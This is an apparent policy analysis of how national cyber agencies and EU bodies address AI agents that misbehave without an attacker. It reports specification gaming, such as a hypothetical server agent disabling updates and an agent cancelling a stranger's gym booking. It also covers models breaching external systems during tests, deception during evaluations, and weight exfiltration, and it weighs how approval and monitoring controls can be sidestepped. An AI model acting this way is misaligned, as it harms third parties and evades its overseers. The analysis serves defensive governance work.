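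Several controls would catch a server agent that lied. The agencies recommend flagging differences between what an agent says it will do and what it does, and having independent systems check its reports against the logs. They also recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete logs. Like OWASP's checks for deception, these controls do little in the basic version of variant (c), where the agent never lies.

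Human approval works whatever makes an agent misbehave, but its value depends on which actions the owner requires it for. The agencies sensibly insist that designers or operators decide this rather than the agent, because an agent that saw nothing wrong with a change would never ask. Their examples of high-impact actions are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. An owner who copied these examples would make the server agent ask before a reset, and perhaps before a reboot, but not before turning off updates. The agent would then have even more reason to turn them off, since doing so would avoid the approval as well as the downtime. The agencies also tell owners to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and an owner who did this carefully would probably notice that turning off updates should require approval too.

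The examples are well chosen for other failures. ITPro reported that an agent had recently erased the production database of PocketOS, a startup, in nine seconds. No monitoring team could have reacted in time, but requiring approval before the deletion could have prevented it.

Least privilege is the most dependable protection for the server, and the agencies treat it as critical. For agents in particular, they add that an agent must not be able to change its own privileges and that the system should check its permission at each request instead of once at start-up. The controls as a whole deserve the grade "named in scope" because some address specification gaming by name. But most of the protection that an ordinary owner can apply without the developer's help comes from controls that apply whatever the cause of the misbehaviour.

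### Incident plans and future risks

The guidance's only specific instruction on incident response is to prepare procedures to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise". An appendix on general cyber security also includes an instruction to test response plans regularly, but it doesn't mention any cause of incidents. Neither passage explains how to respond when an agent misbehaves without having been compromised.

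This gap could leave the problem unfixed. After a compromise, a team typically looks for the intruder, replaces stolen credentials and restores a clean copy of the system. In variant (c) there is no intruder and the credentials are safe. The clean copy would have the same uptime target, so it might well switch off the updates again. The team would need to change the goal or the permissions, and a plan written for compromise would not include that step.

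The agencies soften this by advising staff to give priority to reviewing cases in which a guardrail blocked an agent or a person refused its request. Such a review would pick up a server agent that tried and failed to change the update settings, a case much like the near-misses that American agencies defined in October. In its own summary, which New Business reposted, the NCSC goes further than the text it signed and asks for response plans that cover agents' "failures, misuse and loss of control".

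The chapter on future risks is uneven in the same way. It begins with threat intelligence, the sharing of information about attacks. The agencies point out that existing catalogues focus on weaknesses in language models and industry reports on misuse of AI platforms, so both may miss threats specific to agents. Their remedy includes collecting data on "malicious actors and techniques", but not cases of agents that gamed their goals.

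The second topic, evaluation, applies to every cause. Small changes in a test's wording can alter the result, and tests only partly reproduce real conditions. The agencies conclude that these limits make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. This conclusion weakens their advice to test for specification gaming and gives owners another reason to prefer fixed permissions.

The third topic is the most useful for dealing with misaligned agents. The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts using STPA start with the losses they want to prevent, identify the actions that could lead to them, and work out why the system might take those actions. For the server, the loss would be a break-in through a known weakness. One dangerous action would be switching off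 updates while such weaknesses remain. The possible reasons would include a planted email, a misread instruction and an uptime target. Because the analysis starts with the loss, the same exercise covers all three variants, whereas CSA's workflow map had owners look for places that threat actors might exploit. The agencies also recommend a companion method for investigating incidents, and they want organisations to use both methods on safety and security together. This advice would be better placed in the chapter on deployment than at the end, where it is addressed to researchers and security practitioners.

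### Does AI security belong inside cyber security?

The agencies argue that organisations should manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are IT systems, since they run on ordinary hardware and software and face many of the same threats as other IT. Established principles such as defence in depth (several overlapping layers of protection) already apply to them. A separate AI programme could leave gaps between two teams, or leave an agent without the checks that every other program has to pass.

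The argument is strong in practice because the controls most likely to protect a medium-sized company's server are the ones its IT staff already understand. Such a company has someone who manages permissions but probably no one who studies misaligned objectives.

One objection is that this approach hides what is different about a misaligned objective. The agencies write that agents' autonomy can "amplify conventional cyber risks", which treats the agent as increasing dangers that come from elsewhere. But an agent that turns off updates to improve its score creates a new danger. Ordinary security work also tends to separate trusted software from hostile software, but the server agent is trusted software that does harm to accomplish its assigned task.

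Several of the agencies' own statements support the objection. The agencies concede that governance designed for people does not always suit agents and that traditional analysis of individual components is insufficient. They also warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations and bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives. Security teams already know of malware that checks whether it is in a test environment and behaves well if it is. They remove such malware when they find it, but they have no equally simple response when the program is a product their company bought and wants to keep.

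The agencies are right about who should do the work and which controls should come first. The objection is stronger for diagnosis and recovery, where the remedy depends on the cause. The agencies ignored this in their incident advice, where they added agents to an established response process and kept its assumption that somebody had broken in. To begin with, they could correct this by adding a line to the response plan for agents that nobody has attacked, without creating a separate discipline. The NCSC's summary already has such a line.

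### The gym booking of August 2026

On 10 August 2026 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that an AI assistant had interfered with a gym's booking system. Its user, Andrew, wanted a place in a popular morning class. He used OpenClaw, the open-source agent that CSA has also warned about, running on Anthropic's Claude (Sharma, 2026, *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*). The agent found a flaw in the gym's software and used it to book classes well beyond the permitted period.

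Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and asked the agent about moving to the top. Schneier (2026) quotes its answer in *AI Genie in the Wild*. The agent had found that the software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and had tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew up to third. He told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it replied that it could not add the person back, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

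The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice that classed the incident under "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour", the heading from the joint guidance, and named specification gaming. The agent had completed the task in a way that the user had not explicitly approved and that the agent could not reverse. ASD issued a public warning even though there was no attacker or serious damage, so the notice is "named in scope". ASD also applied the behaviour group to an everyday case, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute concentrates on severe ones.

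Specification gaming describes the incident imperfectly. Accounts differ on what Andrew requested. In the report that Schneier quotes, Andrew asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to do it. If he asked only whether it was possible, the agent mistook a question for an order, which makes the case closer to variant (b), the misread instruction. If he asked for the move, the agent did take a shortcut, but it got him only to third place, so it did not fulfill even the literal request. ASD partly allows for this by also mentioning ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries.

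The case tests the joint guidance's advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, which ASD repeated to individuals in the notice. Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, but the danger came from what the agent could access, which Andrew had no easy way of knowing in advance.

Andrew would also have found it hard to apply least privilege. The joint guidance mostly concerns agents inside an organisation that controls their permissions. Andrew could restrict the agent to the gym's website and his own account, but the website let any account cancel a stranger's place, and only the gym or its software supplier could have prevented that.

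Human approval would have worked better if the software had enforced it. Andrew was exchanging messages with the agent throughout, but it acted between two of his messages and told him afterwards. He needed a rule that let the agent look up bookings freely but required it to ask before changing any. ASD's advice that a person should "review, approve and monitor" an agent's actions, especially those affecting other users, comes close to this. Asking for reversible actions would have helped less, because the agent cancelled the place before learning that it could not restore it.

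ASD also told organisations that run online services to expect agents to find vulnerabilities "at speed and scale", and recommended that developers scan their software and authenticate users properly. Schneier treats the story almost entirely as a reason to improve cyber defences. This is partly fair, since a malicious person could have exploited the same flaw. But fixing one gym's software leaves the agent just as likely to exploit the next flaw it finds, so ASD was right to advise the owners of agents as well as the owners of websites.

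The facts of the incident are less certain than its classification. They come from what one user, Andrew, told one broadcaster. He works for a company that sells AI products, which led some of Schneier's readers to doubt the story. ASD attributes the details to the broadcaster and does not claim to have investigated. Even if parts of the story turn out to be exaggerated, the notice is still good evidence of what the agency considers its responsibility.

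### Other notices

In a related notice on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had described a test in which OpenAI measured the maximum cyber capability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, with the usual safeguards off. To get the test's solution, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in software that OpenAI hosted, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models.

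This is a clearer case of specification gaming than the gym booking, because the models went looking for the answer instead of solving the problem. But ASD did not use the term in July. It presented the event mainly as a sign of growing capability and wrote at some length about how agents could help defenders. It also asked organisations for "strong model alignment" and controls against unintended behaviour, and referred them to the joint guidance. Eighteen days later, it classed the gym booking, a far smaller incident, by its cause. ASD may have become more confident in the vocabulary, or it may have found the gym easier to discuss than a large developer's unreleased model.

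News reports called the gym booking Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but a more serious case had already happened. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered the government's Medicare Statistics Portal in June and accessed public and non-public files. The government revealed this only in September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. Given such delays, public notices are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave.

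The NCSC published nothing quite like the gym notice. Its technology chief's statement in early August concerned models that had acted without an attacker, but according to UK Defence Journal, the agency did not discuss individual cases. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models* (2026) also quotes the AI Security Institute, which said that harm may come from deliberate misuse or from capable agents taking "unintended action beyond their authorised scope". The NCSC's practical advice of 20 August also responded to several incidents together and did not classify any one of them.

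CISA does not appear to have issued a comparable notice, although some of the summer's best-known incidents involved American developers. This is weak evidence of indifference, because CISA addressed the problem in other publications and defined control incidents with NIST and NSA in October. But an American business that relied only on CISA's warnings would have heard much more about attackers than about misbehavior by its own agents.

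### Whose position is it?

Six agencies signed the joint guidance, calling themselves "the authoring agencies" throughout without saying who wrote which part. Each agency accepted the text by signing it, but might not have raised specification gaming on its own, and its staff may not act on the passage. Negotiation can also make a joint text broader than any signatory's usual position, because agencies often find it easier to let a partner add a paragraph than to argue about removing it.

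The agencies' separate publications are a better guide. CISA (2026) lists privilege escalation, "emergent behaviors" and accountability gaps as the new risks in its announcement. It leaves out misaligned goals, specification gaming and deception, and closes by urging readers to defend against "agentic AI-related threats". Emergent behaviour can occur without an attacker, so CISA did not narrow the guidance to attacks, but readers of the announcement would learn little about agents that game their goals.

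The NCSC is more explicit in its summary. It warns that an agent can interpret goals "in ways that a human would not expect", and tells organisations to consider what would happen if an agent misunderstood its task or exceeded its intended scope, as well as if someone manipulated it. Together with the request for response plans that cover loss of control, this is reasonable evidence that the NCSC held the broader view in its own right by mid-May.

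ASD has taken up the behaviour group most fully, because it has used the group to classify a real event. It called the text Five Eyes guidance in its July notice and "ASD's" in its notice on the gym.

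## European Union, July 2025 to July 2026: the AI Office and the cyber security agency

No EU agency co-authored the five countries' joint guidance, and the EU has published nothing quite like it. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most capable models to assess loss of control, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, advises organisations that run ordinary computer systems, but in July 2026 it wrote almost entirely about attackers.

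### The Code of Practice and who has to follow it

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the market. These companies must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act leaves the details open, so independent experts wrote a code of practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and signatories can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show that it complies in some other way.

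The experts who chaired the drafting of the code assumed that its safety and security chapter would apply to about five to 15 providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only that chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

### Loss of control as a systemic risk

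The chapter *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. None of these requires an attacker, so the definition counts as "named in scope". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must always assess this risk, along with cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

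The drafters describe cyber offence mainly as a model helping malicious people, for example by making a sophisticated attack easier. A model breaking into a stranger's system on its own initiative fits better under loss of control, though a provider may have to assess the event under both headings.

An appendix lists tendencies that can create systemic risk. One is "lawlessness", which includes acting without reasonable regard for other people's legally protected interests. This term fits the Australian gym booking better than "specification gaming" does, because the agent cancelled a stranger's place. Another is poor coordination between AI systems, which was the problem in the experiment where models overused a shared resource.

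Samwald and colleagues also define deception by its result, as behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", such as doing worse on purpose when a test seems to be under way. A tester therefore does not have to establish what the model knew. The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object would probably count as deception.

Under the chapter's security section, signatories must protect their models against "insider threats", and the glossary counts AI models among the possible insiders, for example when a model copies out its own weights. This is surprising because security advice elsewhere usually treats the model as something to defend. The duty covers only the provider's own premises, so it does not protect a customer whose agent acts against the customer's systems.

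The threshold for a systemic risk is high. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and one company's unpatched server falls far short of that. But the threshold applies to the model, not to a single deployment. If a popular model tended to skip updates to avoid downtime on the servers it managed, thousands of companies could have the same weakness at once, and the model's provider would have good reason to treat the tendency as a systemic risk.

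### What a signatory assesses and reports

Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies the model's risks and writes scenarios for each. The signatory then tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. If the risk is unacceptable, even after allowing for errors in the tests, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead.

A loss-of-control scenario might involve an agent that disables security measures because they interfere with its task. The chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but signatories are supposed to consider the software that others may foreseeably build the model into. A provider that sells only the model therefore cannot ignore server agents built on it. Testing must also include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour, which might reveal reboot avoidance even if nobody had thought of it beforehand.

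The rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable are weaker. Signatories normally sort each risk into tiers, which they must define by the model's capabilities and may also define by its propensities. The server agent needs no unusual capability, since almost any agent with the right permission can change a setting. A provider could therefore put a model in a low tier for loss of control even if the model often took such shortcuts. The drafters limit this problem by requiring signatories to consider all the earlier findings, but they leave much to the company's judgement.

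By the day of release, the signatory normally gives the AI Office a report on the model. It contains the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and an argument for why the remaining risk is acceptable. It also describes how the signatory intends the model to behave, which officials can compare with its actual behaviour to judge misalignment. The signatory usually has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

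Deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm.

| Harm to which the model contributed, directly or indirectly | First report due after the provider learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
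| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report does not have to include a full analysis of the cause, which can come later. This suits incidents involving agents, because the cause of an agent's misbehaviour can take weeks to establish.

Incident reporting is "covered by effect" because the deadlines start from harm. This makes it narrower than CAISI's clause on uncompromised models, which required only a possible threat. A provider would not have to report that an agent had switched off a server's updates. If an intruder later got in through the unpatched weakness, a report might be due within five days, but only if somebody told the provider that its model had played a part. The code asks signatories to tell customers how to report incidents. It also takes account of near misses, as American agencies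 later did for control incidents. Switching off the server's updates could plausibly count as a near miss, which can oblige the provider to revise its report on the model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models that were already on the market, enforcement begins in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

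The Office can demand documents, test a model and order a provider to reduce its risks. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and, in extreme cases, take a model off the EU market. The unit with these powers has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

A few days before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake this for a broad pause. The duties on general-purpose models became enforceable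 on schedule, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment enlarged the AI Office's role.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on their recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern the models' own conduct, so the Office has begun to apply the wider definition.

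The AI Office still depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports a complaint from Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament. He objected that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI may still have met its reporting deadline, because reports to the Office are confidential and a member of parliament might not hear of one. In a November open letter, which Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and said they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

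### ENISA's view of frontier AI

On 7 July 2026 ENISA (2026) published its *view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, a set of recommendations to help national authorities, policymakers, defenders and service providers face "machine-speed threats". It focuses on "immediate and mid-term cybersecurity challenges", above all the speed at which AI finds weaknesses in software. One organisation told the agency that it had listed about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the same quarter of 2026. With the newest AI tools, it then found about 500 a day.

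In this account, ENISA mostly treats agents as attackers' tools or targets. Attackers use them to find and exploit weaknesses without human help, and agents on employees' computers and in their browsers give attackers new ways in. ENISA does not discuss agents that exploit loopholes in their goals or deceive their owners.

ENISA comes closest to addressing harm without an attacker in its advice on patching. A fast attack may leave only a few minutes to respond, which is too little time for the committees that approve changes to a company's systems to meet, so operators of critical services may have to let software install fixes by itself. ENISA warns that automated updates "could accidentally break systems" and that AI-written patches could introduce new weaknesses. The server agent in variant (c), reboot avoidance, faces the same trade-off between downtime and exposure, and gives far too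 much weight to downtime. However, ENISA's warning is about faulty patches and does not cover an agent that has a reason to avoid patching.

The passage on patching is "covered by effect", because an outage is a loss of availability. "Covered by shared safeguards" is a fair label for the rest of the document. ENISA recommends human approval at important points, tools whose actions people can audit, and monitoring that learns normal behaviour and flags departures from it. But it also urges organisations to automate patching and incident response to keep pace with attackers. An organisation that takes that advice will let software change more settings with less supervision, which makes the limits on the software more important.

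ENISA's staff made their last edits on 19 June, a month before news of the Hugging Face break-in, so they can't have drawn on that incident. They could have used the Five Eyes agencies' passage on specification gaming, which came out before ENISA completed its first internal draft on 4 May.

ENISA's executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, has since rejected the idea that agents escape human control, in an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR that Daily Baltic's *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026) summarises. He said that people set the agents' goals and that problems arise when people give them too much freedom or overlook what their tools can do. The agents then exploit loopholes, which he described as overly flexible instructions.

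This is a fair description of specification gaming, and it supports the sensible advice that owners tighten permissions and instructions. It fits less well when a model acquired an unwanted goal in training, because the owner's instructions did not cause the problem. An interview is also a poor substitute for guidance, because a company cannot base a deployment plan on a few remarks to a broadcaster.

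ENISA's public statements in the autumn still focused on attackers, as in the Euronews headline *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). Kitson's *European cyber security watchdog* (2026) reports that ENISA called the threat level "substantial" in its November assessment of the EU's cyber security, and blamed geopolitical tensions and advances in AI. ENISA published a general survey of threats, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026*, in September, but does not appear to have issued guidance specifically on AI agents by early December 2026.

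### The Commission's Action Plan

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the same date and much the same emphasis as ENISA's view. The "AI-specific cybersecurity risks" it lists are "data and model poisoning, adversarial attacks, and prompt injection", all of which come from attackers. The Commission acknowledges that systemic risks "may not only occur in the cyber domain", but its example is the misuse of AI in biology. The plan omits loss of control, although that is one of the four risks in the code that the Commission endorsed.

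The omission matters less for developers than for everyone else, because the plan relies on the AI Act and the code to supervise the most advanced models, so providers still have to assess loss of control. The Commission also intends to fund a European capacity for evaluating models in 2027. The capacity "must include cybersecurity" but can cover other systemic risks, and could well extend to misaligned models. The plan's grade is therefore "covered by shared safeguards".

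Two of the projects could give ordinary organisations guidance on agents that misbehave without an attacker. From the third quarter of 2026, ENISA is to issue guidance on protection against AI-powered threats and on the "secure integration of AI in cybersecurity operations". A company that lets an agent manage its patches is integrating AI in this way, and would need to know how the agent can go wrong.

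The other project is a platform, planned for the end of 2026, where operators of critical infrastructure and public authorities can try out AI for security work. ENISA is to run it with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Commission stresses that the platform is for testing how well a model performs a security task, and that assessing the model's risks is a separate exercise requiring different skills. This distinction is reasonable for supervising developers but awkward for buyers, because a performance test alone would not detect an agent that skips updates.

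### German and French guidance

National agencies in the EU have covered the design of agents in more depth than ENISA has. In August 2025 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, jointly published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*. Under zero trust, no user or program gets access merely because it is already inside the network. The agencies apply this approach to language models that use tools, and recommend narrow permissions, isolated environments, monitoring and human oversight.

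Most of the dangers the document describes are attacks, especially indirect prompt injection, so it counts as "covered by shared safeguards". But the approach would also limit a misaligned agent. A server system built on these principles would treat the model's request to switch off updates as untrusted until something other than the model had approved it.

ANSSI had given stricter advice in its April 2024 recommendations on generative AI. Although it sorted the threats into types of attack, it advised organisations not to let AI systems carry out critical actions on their computer systems automatically. Under this advice, an owner who regarded update settings as critical would have kept the agent away from them in all three variants. This protects the server more reliably than anything in ENISA's view, but it conflicts with ENISA's suggestion that some operators may need autonomous patching.

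### Mandates and links

ENISA has a permanent mandate under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. It gives advice, helps member states cooperate and prepares certification schemes, but it cannot give orders to companies. The Act defines a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt computer networks and systems or harm their users. An agent that disables updates fits this definition even if nobody has tampered with it, so ENISA could write about such agents without a change in the law.

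The AI Office is part of the European Commission's administration and has no separate legal personality. The Commission set it up in 2024 and uses it to exercise its AI Act powers over general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most of the organisations that use AI.

The AI Office and ENISA are formally connected through the AI Act's Advisory Forum, where ENISA has a permanent seat. When the forum met in November 2026, one of its groups discussed whether future work should cover agents, according to Uuk. The Action Plan adds joint projects. In one, the Commission is to coordinate with ENISA on criteria for giving European organisations safe access to powerful cyber models. The plan does not set up a routine for passing the AI Office's incident reports to ENISA, though a few anonymised cases would be very useful for advice to owners.

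The political concern behind the plan was dependence on foreign AI more than misbehaving AI. The most advanced models come from outside the EU, and the Commission worries that others can "suddenly switch off" systems Europe relies on. The concern was practical in July 2026. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a US export-control directive that had just forced Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two of its most capable models, which in effect disabled them for every customer. A government in that position will naturally give priority to access and to European alternatives.

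### Does a gap remain for organisations that deploy agents?

Csernatoni and Pawlak, who write for the think tank Carnegie Europe, argue that EU rules put too much weight on AI developers and too little on the organisations that deploy AI. A single test can be enough to approve an ordinary product, but a test before release shows only part of what an agent will do, because its behaviour changes with its surroundings and tools. They want requirements for agents in operation: clear limits on their actions, logs, continuous monitoring, reports of failures, and a way to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes.

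They name misalignment as one source of loss of control, and one of their cases had no attacker. In February 2026 Microsoft confirmed that a bug had caused its Copilot assistant to summarise confidential emails for weeks, despite settings that should have prevented it. The cause was a coding error, not a misaligned objective, but the incident shows that trusted AI can breach confidentiality in normal use. Most of their other evidence concerns hijacking and misuse. For instance, they explain that training can make agents indifferent to how they reach a goal, but their example is an agent that obeys a planted instruction. Their argument for monitoring agents as they work also applies to misaligned agents.

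EU law arguably already deals with much of this. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must make them resilient to errors and faults and design them for human oversight. Organisations that deploy them must assign trained staff to oversee them, monitor how they work and keep logs. Providers must also report serious incidents, including malfunctions. These duties apply even when there is no attacker, and they resemble the list that Csernatoni and Pawlak propose.

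But they apply only to particular uses. They would cover an agent that serves as a safety component in an electricity network, but not one that looks after an accounting firm's server. Most of the duties have also been postponed to December 2027 or later, and member states have been slow to set up national supervision. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, 高 reports.

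NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cyber security, covers such agents better in critical sectors. It applies to 18 sectors, including energy, health and transport, and requires organisations to prepare for all hazards, including accidents and failures. When they report a significant incident, they must indicate whether they suspect a malicious cause, so they have to report incidents without one too. A hospital whose agent left its servers exposed would have to manage that risk and report any serious disruption that followed. For these organisations, an agent that misbehaves without an attacker is therefore "covered by effect".

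The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, may help smaller firms a little. It requires manufacturers to install security updates automatically by default where appropriate. But it also requires them to give users an easy way to opt out, which an agent with the user's permissions could use.

The gap is therefore real for the accounting firm and much narrower for the hospital. Both lack practical advice. Neither ENISA nor the AI Office has told owners of agents to list the actions an agent must never take, or to block those actions outside the model, as the NCSC did in August 2026. ENISA needs no new powers to give this advice, and the guidance it owes under the Action Plan would be an obvious place for it.

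## Whether mandate, institute ties or politics explains the differences

ENISA has the legal power to warn owners about agents that misbehave without an attacker, but has not used it. The NCSC already had such a power in 2025 but did not use it until 2026. An agency's everyday job, its ties to an AI safety institute and its government's politics therefore need testing as explanations alongside the law.

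The table shows the differences that mandate, institute ties or politics would have to explain. It shortens the four grades to "named", "effect", "shared" and "excluded". The last column covers the server agent that turns off updates because of (a) a planted email, (b) a misread instruction or (c) its uptime target. The notices are from the same body, regardless of date.

| Document | Date | Scope statement | Threat list | Controls | Notices | The uptime case |
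|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, research agenda | May 2025 | Named | Named | Named, as research | Named | All three in principle, with severe harm first |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | July 2025 | Named | Named | Named, but incident reports by effect | None | Any variant, if the harm could spread widely |
| NCSC, post on prompt injection | December 2025 | Excluded | Excluded | Shared | None at the time | (a) only, though some limits would stop all three |
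| CAISI, request for information | January 2026 | Effect | Effect | None, since it asks questions | None | (a), and (b) and (c) if they may harm security |
| IMDA, framework for agents | January 2026, revised in May | Named | Named | Named | None | (b) clearly, (a) and (c) less so |
| Australian Signals Directorate and five partners, joint guidance | May 2026 | Named | Named | Named | Named by the Australians, not by CISA | All three |
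| CSA, addendum on agents | Draft October 2025, final June 2026 | Shared | Named | Named in part | Shared | All three, despite the scope statement |
| ENISA, view on frontier AI | July 2026 | Shared | Effect, for faulty patches | Shared | None | (a) in outline, (b) and (c) not mentioned |
| NCSC, interim advice | August 2026 | Named | Named | Named | Named, in general terms | (b) and (c) by description, with permissions that stop all three |
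| NIST, NSA and CISA, control incidents | October 2026 | Named | Named | Named | CISA's concern attackers | (c) clearly, (b) doubtfully, (a) not at all |

Seven of the ten threat lists name model-initiated misbehaviour, but only six of the scope statements do. CSA accounts for the difference.

### Two agencies under one government

Comparing two bodies in the same country holds national politics roughly constant. If mandate matters, the body responsible for security should write more narrowly than the other.

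Singapore's CSA and IMDA are the closest match, because one minister oversees both and both wrote voluntary advice for organisations that run agents. IMDA's framework lists an agent's own mistakes among the harms it covers and does not exclude them elsewhere. CSA's scope statement follows the Cybersecurity Act, but its threat list goes well beyond the Act. Mandate therefore explains CSA's scope statement but not its threat list. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, treats IMDA's framework and CSA's earlier discussion paper as a single "operational roadmap". A company that used both would learn about attackers mainly from CSA and about errors mainly from IMDA.

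In Britain, the AI Security Institute was studying misaligned models in 2025 while the NCSC wrote about hijacking, as their jobs would suggest. But by August 2026 the NCSC was telling organisations to plan for agents that take their goals too literally, even though its legal basis had not changed.

The gap between agencies is widest in the EU. The AI Office supervises developers under a code that defines loss of control, while ENISA writes about attackers, though its mandate would let it cover more than that.

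The evidence is most mixed for the two American agencies, CISA and NIST. CISA has a weaker legal basis than NIST for calling the server case an incident, and its own announcements focus on attackers. But it also signed the joint guidance and the October practices, both of which are broader than the request from NIST's CAISI.

In three of the four jurisdictions, the security agency initially took a narrower view than the body it is compared with. In the fourth, this was true at least of the documents the agency wrote alone. The pattern is suggestive, but if each comparison were a coin toss, all four would come out this way one time in 16.

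Agencies' legal mandates explain very little of the difference, because all of this advice is voluntary and no statute stopped an agency from giving it. Their everyday work explains more. People who spend their days on intrusions tend to use intruders as examples, which is probably why CSA's ScamSeer table gives malicious tools as the cause and the joint guidance illustrates behaviour risks with a dishonest employee. The same habit would account for an incident plan that covers only compromised agents. In each of these cases, the agency had accepted the wider risk in principle but focused on attackers in the details.

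An agency's mandate also determines whom it addresses. The British institute and the AI Office deal with developers and prioritise severe harm, while the NCSC, CSA and IMDA write for system owners.

### Ties to a safety institute

CAISI is the best evidence that institute ties explain the differences. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and when it asked the public about agent security, it used two terms from alignment research, "specification gaming" and "misaligned objectives". CSA, which did not begin as a safety institute, left AI safety out.

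CAISI's descent from a safety institute cannot by itself explain why it added a clause on uncompromised models. Its origin was the same in January 2025, when its staff tested agents only against planted instructions, so something else must have changed over the following year. The clause is also narrower than the joint guidance that six cyber agencies wrote. If descent from a safety institute determined coverage, CAISI's clause should be the broader one.

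Institute ties don't explain CSA's approach well either. In their joint paper, CSA and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, framed the problem mostly around attackers. The clearest passage on misaligned agents in CSA's addendum comes from OWASP, which works on software security.

Safety institutes are also connected across borders through a network that governments set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the AI Security Institute, its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The US, UK, EU and Singapore all belong, so membership can't explain why their texts differ.

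New Zealand does not belong to the network, but its cyber centre signed the joint guidance that describes specification gaming and deception. A country outside the network can evidently endorse the view that agents may misbehave without an attacker, though New Zealand may have just accepted wording that its partners supplied.

The network has tested agents directly. It published the results of its third joint exercise on 17 July 2025, when members met in Vancouver. The exercise aimed to build better, shared ways of testing agents, according to the network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Britain, Singapore and Japan led the work. Participants included Canada, the EU and France, and Australia also contributed. The subjects included leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber security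 tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The EU therefore had officials who had tested agents a year before ENISA published its view on frontier AI. But they worked in the AI Office, and ENISA's text shows little sign that what they learned about agents reached the agency. These tests might not have taught ENISA about misaligned objectives anyway. A test for leaks can show that an agent gives away private data during ordinary work, but the leak alone doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or disclosed the data because doing so served its goal.

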